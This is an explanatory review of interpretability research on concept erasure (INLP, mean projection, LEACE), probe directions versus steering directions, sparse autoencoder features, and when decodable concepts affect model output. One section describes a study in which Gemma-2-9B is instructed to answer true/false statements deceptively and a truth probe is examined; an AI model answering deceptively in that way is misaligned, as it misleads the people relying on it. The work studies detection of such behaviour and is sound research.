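In the example with six fruits and tools, the mean difference is (6, 0), so mean projection sets every word's first number to 0. LEACE uses the slight correlation between the two numbers. It subtracts the second number's average, 2, from the second number and sets the first number to half the result. "Pear" moves from (3, 3) to (0.5, 3), and "saw" moves from (−3, 3) to the same point. The total squared change is 57, compared with 58 for mean projection. The difference is tiny here but can be larger when many dimensions are correlated.

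### The BERT experiment repeated

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each erasure, with the matching random control in brackets. Without any erasure, BERT predicted 94.12% correctly.

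| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 7.05 (12.31) | 12.31 (56.47) | 61.92 (89.65) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

In the repeat, INLP did less damage than its random control for two of the three properties. By the rules of amnesic probing, this gives no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. But the control was hardly fair, because it probably removed far more than INLP did. INLP needed 765 projections for the fine tags and 779 for grammatical relations, and removing that many random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves almost nothing. INLP's own directions overlap, so they remove less. In the version of the experiment with hidden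 words, 900 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 440.

Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove so few directions that the random controls stay near 94%. Erasing the fine tags still causes a drop of 23 points with LEACE and 29 with mean projection, so BERT's output depends on part of speech or on something closely tied to it. But the original estimate of 82 points was about three times too high. The concept whose erasure causes the largest drop also changes, from grammatical relations under the original INLP to the fine tags under both newer methods.

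Restoring the true labels also recovered more accuracy after the newer methods than after INLP. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87.06% after INLP and to about 96.7% after either newer method. These figures can exceed the original 94.12% because the test also trains the output step and gives it labels that BERT never had.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run. They did not repeat the tests of phrase boundaries or names, because the data were unavailable and they expected the newer methods to show no clear effect there either. For phrase boundaries, though, the lack of an effect was the interesting result. The newer methods would probably reproduce it, since erasing 22 directions with INLP did no harm and a gentler method is less likely to do any.

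*LEACE* also describes erasing part of speech from the input to every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An eraser that also meets the condition but doesn't minimise the change raised the loss to 3.24, so meeting the condition does not by itself prevent unrelated damage. LEACE may cause some unrelated damage too. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE was higher than that of a predictor based only on token frequencies, and losing part of speech alone seems unlikely to make a model worse than that.

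### When the probe uses another feature

INLP assumes that a probe trained to read a concept uses only that concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can also use other features, even when the concept alone is enough for a perfect score. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

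In a simple example, each of four people is represented by a number for profession and a second number whose sign gives the person's gender.

| Person | Profession | Gender | Profession after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| D | 1 | −3 | 2 |

A probe that uses only the gender number is perfectly accurate, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the gender and profession numbers is also perfectly accurate, and its margin is larger, at 1.41, because A and B, the people nearest the first probe's boundary, have professions that match their genders. Training therefore selects the second probe. Projecting out its direction replaces the profession number with half the difference between the profession and gender numbers.

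Now suppose a classifier uses only the profession number. After the erasure it can't tell A from B, and it gives A and D different scores although their professions are the same. Under amnesic probing, the fall in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier had used gender, which it never did. The random-direction control is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because in a large space a random direction hardly overlaps with profession.

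Erasing a concept can change a classifier's output even when the classifier didn't use that concept. Kumar and colleagues showed this with classifiers that had no reason to use a concept, because it never varied in their training data. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. The erasure method INLP reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where the concept and the answer agreed 80% of the time, seven rounds of INLP made the classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored. Changing the concept in the input then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

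### When the concept is correlated with the task

Mean projection and LEACE don't rely on a trained probe, and they handle the four people above correctly. A and C have an average of (0, 2), B and D have an average of (0, −2), and the difference between these involves only gender. But if A and B each stand for three people, the averages become (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). The condition PΣ = 0 then requires the eraser to remove the direction (1, 3), which includes some of profession. Any linear score that survives must be a multiple of

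3 × profession − gender.

So even a classifier that had ignored gender would now depend on it. A would score 2 and D would score 6, so anyone who knew that they had the same profession could work out their genders from the scores.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that whenever a two-valued concept and a two-valued task label are correlated, an eraser that meets the condition must either remove all linear information about the task or leave the concept linearly readable among examples with the same task label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes an eraser that also keeps the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. This protects the task, but by the same proof the concept must remain linearly readable among examples with the same task label.

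In a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of those with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A study by He and colleagues compared LEACE with a version that, separately for each diagnosis, removes the average difference between images with and without a tube. New classifiers trained on the vectors were less accurate at detecting collapsed lungs after LEACE, and the per-diagnosis version recovered most of the lost accuracy. Because these classifiers were newly trained, the experiment doesn't show what an existing model uses, but it suggests that much of the fall in accuracy after LEACE can come from the correlation between a concept and the answer.

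### Erasure in recent models

Recent studies have used stricter controls. In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) studied a network that sorts jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into ten classes. They used LEACE to erase all the standard quantities physicists calculate for a jet, such as its mass and number of particles. This removed 17 of the 128 dimensions at the layer they studied and reduced accuracy from 0.746 to 0.413. Random erasures of the same size reduced it to 0.699 on average.

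These random erasures were a harder test than those in the BERT experiments. The network's vectors vary mostly along a few directions, so erasing a direction chosen uniformly at random removes little of what affects the output. Neeraj and Sarkar therefore drew their random directions from those along which jets differ. If BERT's vectors also vary mostly along a few directions, the random controls near 94% made erasing part of speech look more specific than it was.

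They also erased a jet's angle around the beam, which should have no effect because the network's inputs don't change when the whole jet rotates. At the layer where they drew their conclusions, this lowered accuracy no more than random erasures did. At an earlier layer it lowered accuracy by 0.070, more than any of 999 random erasures, and they could not establish why. That drop alone might have led them to conclude that the network used the angle, so they made no claims from LEACE at that layer.

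The correlation problem remains. A small network given only the standard quantities classified jets with an accuracy of 0.600, so erasing them also erases much of the information about the classes. The fall to 0.413 shows that the network depends on directions related to these quantities, but not that it uses the quantities as physicists define them.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives an idea of how often readable features affect the output. It covers three models of electrical brain activity, five medical tasks and 63 features that clinicians and researchers use, which makes 945 combinations. Probes could read the feature in 847 of them. Erasing the feature significantly reduced performance in 648 of those 847 cases (77%), but not in the other 199.

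The 77% figure probably overestimates how many features the models use individually. Many of the features are strongly correlated, so erasing one also partly erases others. A feature also counted as used if erasing it did even slightly more damage than a random erasure, and the study used a simplified version of LEACE that does not minimise the change to the vectors. Even so, readable features that matter seem common in these models, which were all fine-tuned for the task.

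Erasing a concept can change the output only slightly. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe could detect from the vectors of Pythia-70M, a small language model, whether the model had memorised a passage. Projecting out the probe's direction at one layer removed most of this signal there, but the model kept reciting the passages, and the probability of each memorised token fell by only about 5% to 11% on average. The signal partly returned two layers later, so the later layers may have compensated. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a faster recovery, in which a measure of an object's spatial extent was almost as readable one attention step after LEACE as it had been before.

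Erasure can also show that a direction has the opposite effect to the one researchers expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a language model with 160 million parameters at a stage of training when it did worse than chance at choosing between two answers. The suspected cause was a direction that encodes whether a name has already appeared in the prompt. Removing it should therefore have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, a difference of only about eight answers across 300 prompts. Subtracting four times as much reduced accuracy to 0.230, while control directions had little effect. The output seemed to depend on the direction, but the direction did not cause the errors.

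## Is the direction that separates best the direction that changes the output?

The direction that best separates two concepts is usually not the best one for changing the output. Researchers often train a probe to separate two concepts, such as fruits and tools, and then add its direction to the model's vectors to steer the output from one to the other. But a probe can become more accurate by using parts of the vector that have nothing to do with the concept, and adding its direction changes those parts too. The difference between the two classes' mean vectors often steers better, although it separates the classes less well. For some properties, such as whether an answer is correct, neither direction has reliably improved the output.

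### The direction that separates two classes best

Take any direction w and score every vector h by w · h. The average scores of the two classes differ by w · Δ, where Δ is the mean difference. The variance of the scores within a class is wᵀSw. Here S is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among members of the same class and how the numbers vary together. The separation is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation within a class, so

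separation² = (w · Δ)² / (wᵀSw).

Doubling w does not change this ratio, so we can fix w · Δ at 1 and look for the w that makes wᵀSw smallest. At the minimum, the gradient of wᵀSw, which is 2Sw, must be parallel to the gradient of w · Δ, which is Δ. Otherwise a small step could reduce the variance while keeping w · Δ at 1. So Sw is a multiple of Δ, and the best direction, whatever its length, is

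w = S⁻¹Δ.

This is the Fisher discriminant. It has the same direction as Δ if, for example, all the numbers vary equally and independently within each class.

For the six fruits and tools, each number has a variance of 1 within each class, and the two numbers have a within-class covariance of 0.5. Multiplying the mean difference, (6, 0), by S⁻¹ gives (8, −4), which points the same way as (2, −1).

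| Word | Vector | Score along the mean difference (1, 0) | Score along the Fisher discriminant (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| pear | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| plum | (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| hammer | (−2, 2) | −2 | −6 |
| saw | (−3, 3) | −3 | −9 |
| drill | (−4, 1) | −4 | −9 |
| Separation | | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The second number averages 2 in both classes, so it carries no information about the class on its own. It helps because, within each class, words with a high second number tend to have a high first number too, so subtracting some of the second number cancels part of the variation in the first. If the correlation were 0.95 instead of 0.5, the best direction would be (1, −0.95), and the separation would rise from 6 to about 19.

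Suppose we want to move "hammer" to the fruit side. Adding the mean difference to (−2, 2) gives (4, 2), which is the vector for "plum". Raising the first number by the same amount along the Fisher discriminant means adding (6, −3), which gives (4, −1). No word in the table has a second number below 1, so the later layers would receive a vector unlike any in the table. A readout that outputs only the second number stays at 2 after the first edit but falls to −1 after the second.

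### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues described the general distinction between filters and patterns in 2014, in work on brain recordings. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, while a pattern describes how the signal changes the measurements. Suppose one microphone picks up a voice and a fan, and another picks up only the fan. The best filter for the voice subtracts the second recording from the first. But the voice affects only the first recording, so to fake a voice, you would add it there and leave the second unchanged.

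Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the measurements gives the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that for the Fisher discriminant the pattern always points along the mean difference. For the six words, S times (2, −1) is (1.5, 0). Sadeghi and Becker use the covariance over both classes together, which changes only the pattern's length.

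This is a good reason to prefer the mean difference for steering, but steering may still fail because a pattern describes the vectors, not the readout, and the readout may not depend on the concept. Steering along the mean difference also changes anything correlated with the concept in the sample, such as plurality in the earlier example.

### Two directions for one concept at the output step

The same distinction arises when the model predicts the next word. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines one direction for measuring a concept and another for changing it.

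The logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king" is h · (u(queen) − u(king)), where h is the final vector and u gives each token's fixed output vector. If u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and similar differences all point in the same direction, that direction measures gender. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to the dot product of h with that direction.

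To change only gender, we need a vector that raises "queen" relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "king" and the French "roi". Suppose the direction (1, 0) measures gender and (1, 1) measures language. Adding (1, 0) to h raises both scores by 1, while adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. The vector that changes only gender therefore has to be at right angles to the direction that measures language, even though the direction that measures gender may not be.

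Park and colleagues compute the changing direction by multiplying the measuring direction by the inverse covariance of the output vectors. This seems to reverse the Fisher discriminant, which uses an inverse covariance to compute the measuring direction. The two formulas are compatible because Fisher's covariance describes how hidden vectors vary within a class, while this one describes how output vectors vary across the vocabulary. The calculation assumes that unrelated properties of a randomly chosen word, such as its language and its gender, are statistically independent.

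"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports experiments on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between the vectors of paired words pointed in roughly the same direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely and removed "king" from the top five. Adding the same vector did not affect the model's preference between "king" and "King", which differ only in capitalisation.

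This is convincing evidence for two directions at the output step, where the readout is linear and we know its weights. Park and colleagues do not extend the argument to earlier layers, where researchers have to find the best steering direction by experiment.

### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their formula is

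w = (S + λI)⁻¹Δ,

scaled to length 1, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. A small λ gives a direction close to the Fisher discriminant, and a very large one gives the mean difference. For the six words, λ = 0 gives (2, −1), λ = 1 gives (4, −1), and the direction approaches (1, 0) as λ grows. With thousands of dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse, so the researchers need some positive λ anyway.

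They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself on two concepts. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering changed the probability of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive words such as "great" against negative ones such as "terrible". Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could have appeared better only because it disturbed the model more.

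In all six combinations of model and concept, the best directions for reading lay closer to the Fisher discriminant than the best directions for steering did. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The table gives the steering effect of a direction near the best probe, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. In the original experiment, the probe and the steering used different texts. For example, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, but the researchers steered the model after 24 words and a short added phrase. The last column comes from a repeat that matched the texts.

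| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The 130% result is an exception to the advantage of the mean difference, whose effect in Gemma had fallen by about two thirds when an instruction was removed from the prompt. The result still fits the general pattern, because directions somewhat further from the probe steered best.

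The likely explanation is that a step along the probe direction moves only a short way along the mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.25 to 0.46. The probe direction caused fewer side effects per unit of length, which allowed a step 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, but this was not enough to compensate. Counting only the part of each step along the mean difference correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases.

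Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference. In 55 of these, the best directions for reading and the best for steering did not overlap. The one exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where adding the mean difference slightly reduced the model's preference for true answers. The 59 results are not independent, because they come from three models and two concepts. They are also weaker evidence at some layers, where no direction had much effect.

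Exactly which direction steers best is much less certain. In the original sentiment experiment, an intermediate direction was 27% to 56% more effective than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The gap in steering between the probe direction and the mean difference may also depend on the concept. The researchers used a third concept, whether the model lacked a correct answer, to make models say "I don't know" more often. The probe direction did this about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but less well in LLaMA.

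### Which parts of a probe's direction affect the answer

A direction can also be partly useful. To see which parts matter, researchers can break it up with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

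h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant,

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ its direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, connect this to Haufe's distinction. The encoder detects features, so its weights may also reflect unrelated signals, whereas the decoder's directions are the more natural choice for representing the features themselves.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The paper ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder in two ways, by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe (|w · dᵢ|) and by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to a small change in the feature's activation.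 The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

The researchers then erased groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the vector. Erasing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and erasing 54 changed 27%. Erasing sets of the same size that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and erasing random sets changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" throughout. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%, a much smaller gap.

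They also compared several ways of choosing 16 features:

| Features erased | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Erasing the features in the first row changed the most answers, which complicates the claim in the paper's title. The researchers chose these features without using the model's output. They ranked them by contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active each feature is as well as how closely it aligns with the probe. Projecting out the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the output did depend on that direction. A feature can align closely with a probe but rarely be active, and erasing an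 inactive feature changes nothing. The experiment is therefore better evidence against judging features by alignment alone than against using probes to find features that affect the output.

Erasing features can also change a model's answers without correcting them. In a test on 800 statements with a model instructed to deceive, erasing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influenced which word the model chose, but removing them did not make it more honest. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

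### Failures that a probe can detect but steering does not correct

In medicine, a signal that detects likely mistakes would be much more useful if it could also be used to correct them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) investigated this with Llama-3.1-8B and multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The study focused on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and labelled its wrong answers to them "overthinking". These mistakes seemed good candidates for correction because the model was evidently able to answer the questions.

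A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy. Always choosing the more common class would have scored 66.7%, so the signal is weak, though statistically reliable. The probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. (The paper's abstract incorrectly calls the 71.6% "balanced" accuracy.) A different probe, which distinguished overthinking from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

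Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 test questions. These included mean differences, probe directions, edits at several layers and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with the mean difference for each type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4), so a small benefit remains possible. Adding the part shared by the different types of failure reduced accuracy by 12.1 points.

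The edits changed 38% to 56% of answers in the three conditions where Liu checked, and the same code also steered refusals. Erasing the mean-difference direction for overthinking lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. The output therefore seems to depend on this direction or on something that overlaps with it. About 88% of the overthinking direction coincided with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers, and Liu suggests that the failure signal is entangled with the reasoning the task needs.

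Another, simpler reason may be that a fixed vector is the same for every question, while the correct option varies. The probe may detect signs of confusion without identifying the correct option. It also used the model's vector at the end of the answer. At the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, the probe's accuracy was only 54.4%, so much of the signal develops too late to prevent the mistake. A small nonlinear network that adjusted its edit to each vector did somewhat better. It gained 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

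A more accurate probe does not necessarily give a better direction for steering. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles step by step, including backtracking from dead ends. By the end of the model's working, linear probes predicted whether its final answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. Steering with the mean difference instead of the probe direction may help with truthfulness or sentiment, but here neither gave a consistent improvement, and nor did vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In one comparison on 256 puzzles, the mean difference corrected five answers and spoiled four, and the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three.

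### Vectors that steer without revealing the answer

The reverse also occurs. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made such vectors for 12 tasks in six models. Each vector was the average representation of prompts with worked examples minus the average for prompts without them.

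Nadaf tested whether the answer was readable using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to vectors from earlier layers. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring ones in more than 10% of cases, and steering as successful if it gave the right answer in more than 10% of cases.

| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
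| Logit lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens did not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a function vector produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens found it in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Passing the function vectors themselves through the output step gave mostly unrelated tokens, even when they steered with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf calls the pattern "universal" and states that steering always did at least as well as the logit lens, but the three cases in the top right cell contradict this.

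"Not decodable" is also too strong a description for many of the ten cases. The logit lens detects only information that already lies along the output vectors. Nadaf trained a nonlinear probe that could use other directions, and it recovered the answer in five of the ten. A control with shuffled labels ruled out some apparent successes in which the probe had only learned which colours are common answers.

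Steering and the logit lens also test different things. The function vector probably carries the task, "name the capital", while the logit lens tests for the answer, "Paris". Nadaf took the logit lens readings from prompts that had neither examples nor a function vector, so the model may not yet have been doing the task. Steering counted as successful if the right word appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas the logit lens test covered only the next one. These differences may account for some of the gap. The safer conclusion is that a vector can change the output without resembling the words it produces, so failing to decode an answer with the logit lens does not show that a direction has no effect.

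### Detection and steering across many concepts

Comparisons that use only two or three concepts may depend on which ones the researchers choose. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained the methods on 144 short examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

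In the detection test, each method had to tell whether a new text contained the concept. Some texts used a related word in another sense, to catch methods that only recognised the word. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while an edit introduced the concept. Another language model gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 gave 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any of them made the final score zero, so a method could not do well by repeating the concept if the response ignored the instruction or was not fluent.

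The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but it was worse at steering than asking the model to include the concept. Asking was the best steering method, and finetuning came second. The researchers' own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, was competitive on both tests. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, a trained probe and the mean difference can detect concepts equally well in this benchmark but steer differently, so detection scores alone would not have shown which to use for steering.

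The mean difference did well at detection in AxBench but had a low AUC in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different. Deciding whether a text mentions a bridge is probably easier than deciding which of several answers to the same question is true. AxBench also scored every token and kept the highest score, while Sadeghi and Becker used only the last token.

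Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tests in AxBench, but the choice of features may have been part of the reason. A language model had written the description of each feature, and a feature with the wrong description will fail regardless of its effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topics using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users label their posts with tags such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Steering with these features worked almost as well as a light form of finetuning, though not as well as prompting. They also selected features by their estimated effect on the output, so part of the improvement came from choosing features that were likely to work for steering. But Jørgensen and Hansen report that steering also worked surprisingly well when they selected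 features only by how closely they matched the tags.

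## Where and when does a readable concept come to affect the output?

A readable concept affects the output only if later parts of the network use it from the layer and token where the probe finds it. Whether they do can differ between layers only a few apart, or between neighbouring tokens. It can also change during training, because a network may encode a concept long before its output responds to it. Even after training, some models give wrong answers when a probe can read the right ones from their vectors. In one such case, involving logical validity, most of the information reaches the logits and is lost only in the final choice between "yes" and "no".

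### A network that counts shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching at every layer of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, usually called CLS, collects information from the patches through attention. The network computes its answer from this token's final vector.

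Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer network to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. Each shape was either a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three. The network learned to count perfectly, even on new images. Huang and Chang then ran it on pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle (count 2) and a copy without the rectangle (count 1), and copied selected vectors from one run into the other at a single layer each time.

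Copying the rectangle's vectors into the blank patches of the second image changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only when the copying was done in early layers. This makes sense if early layers mostly represent what is in each patch.

In the middle layers, the researchers copied the vector for the square from one image to the other. When they copied it from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the network answered 2. When they copied it the other way, the network answered 1, although the image still contained two shapes. The square looks the same in both images, so its vector must have contained information that attention had brought in from the rest of the image.

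Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from a single token. The table compares the probes with the effect of copying a token present in both images.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Early | Low | No |
| Square | Middle | Rising, but still imprecise | Yes |
| Square | Last | Over 90% | No |
| Summary token | Middle | Over 90% | No |
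| Summary token | Last | Over 90% | Yes |

Their tentative explanation is that attention moves the count from the shapes to the summary token over several layers. In the middle layers the transfer is unfinished, so changing a shape's vector still changes what reaches the summary token. The summary token already contains a fairly accurate count, but attention is still adding to it, and these additions can outweigh whatever the researchers copied in. By the last layers the transfer is over, so only the summary token affects the output.

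The network's design explains part of this pattern. The network does not use the vectors for the shapes after the last layer, so at that point they cannot affect the answer, however accurately they encode the count. In a language model, the same is true of every position except the last. The result for the summary token in the middle layers resembles the earlier example of a network with two copies of a concept.

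The claim that the shapes' middle-layer vectors are "weakly decodable" is less certain. The probes had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 images, with 768 numbers per vector, while success in the copying test often only required changing the answer from 1 to 2. A vector might encode that there is another shape without encoding the total. In support of this, copying the rectangle's vectors from an image with three shapes into one with only the rectangle raised the answer to 2 at some middle layers but never to 3.

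Huang and Chang found the same general pattern across the 20 pairs of images they tested, but they used only one small network and one artificial task. The layers at which a concept matters will probably differ in other networks.

Position also matters in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, this recovered the answer for 17% of the vectors in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most positions therefore did not supply the answer in a form the second run could use.

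### Readable early in training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined how the relationship between probes and output develops during training. The study used six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. For four kinds of task, Xun measured how well a probe could read a variable from the residual stream and how well the model's logits distinguished the answers. Xun also added the probe's direction to the residual stream and measured how much the answer's logit changed relative to its strongest competitor's.

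The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The logits took much longer to reflect the variable. In the largest model, their AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Steering had almost no effect at any stage. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the result was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions of the same length. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering made the answer less likely. The only significant improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. Xun acknowledges that this improvement may well be noise, since chance alone would put about two of 48 results outside this range, but considers the four early results harder to dismiss because they have the same sign and occurred close together.

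Xun fixed two hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting the data. The first was about whether the onset of these developments shifts with model size, and the second was about whether they progress consistently over training. The results settled neither. The estimated slope for model size was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. For training time, three models met the criterion and three did not, so there was no majority. Xun's explanation is that readability, the logits and the effect of steering develop at different times, so no single onset can describe them all.

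It is doubtful that these results show models forming a concept before they use it. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, even the smallest model already had a near-perfect probe score. The variable may be copied from the input, much as Leung's probe could classify adjectives before any layer had run. This is more likely because Xun's tasks are controlled contrasts between answer formats. The checkpoints also do not include an untrained model for comparison.

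The steering test was also narrow. Xun added only the probe's own direction, at one place in the network, and the mean difference often steers better. Xun reasonably defends this as the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for changing the output. But a negative result does not mean that the output does not depend on the variable. By the end of training, the logits of the 2.8-billion-parameter model distinguished the answers with an AUC of 0.968, so the variable, or something closely correlated with it, was evidently reaching the output by some route that the steering did not affect.

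Xun goes further and argues that the output depends less and less on the variable. In the largest model, the typical size of the vectors' component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, while the effect of a step of length 1, divided by this size, remained tiny. But this ratio shrinks as the component grows, even if the effect of each step stays the same. Multiplying the effect of a step by the component's size would instead estimate the component's total influence, and that product could have increased.

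The measurements were also least precise in the two largest models, where the claim matters most. The noise level in those models was about 0.029 and 0.033 logits, while the largest steering effect anywhere in the study was 0.016 logits. Xun repeated the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2, another openly available model, and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

### When training starts to favour a concept

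Grammar is a clearer example of a delay between readability and behaviour. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracks subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M during training. A probe's ability to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural rose fastest around step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones rose fastest around step 1,400. The order was the same in the earlier Pythia-6.9B example.

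Some of the early rise may again come from the input. A baseline using only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. The probe reached about 93% after roughly 1,000 steps, so it eventually used more than that word, but it improved fastest before then. The probe and the behavioural test also used different sentences.

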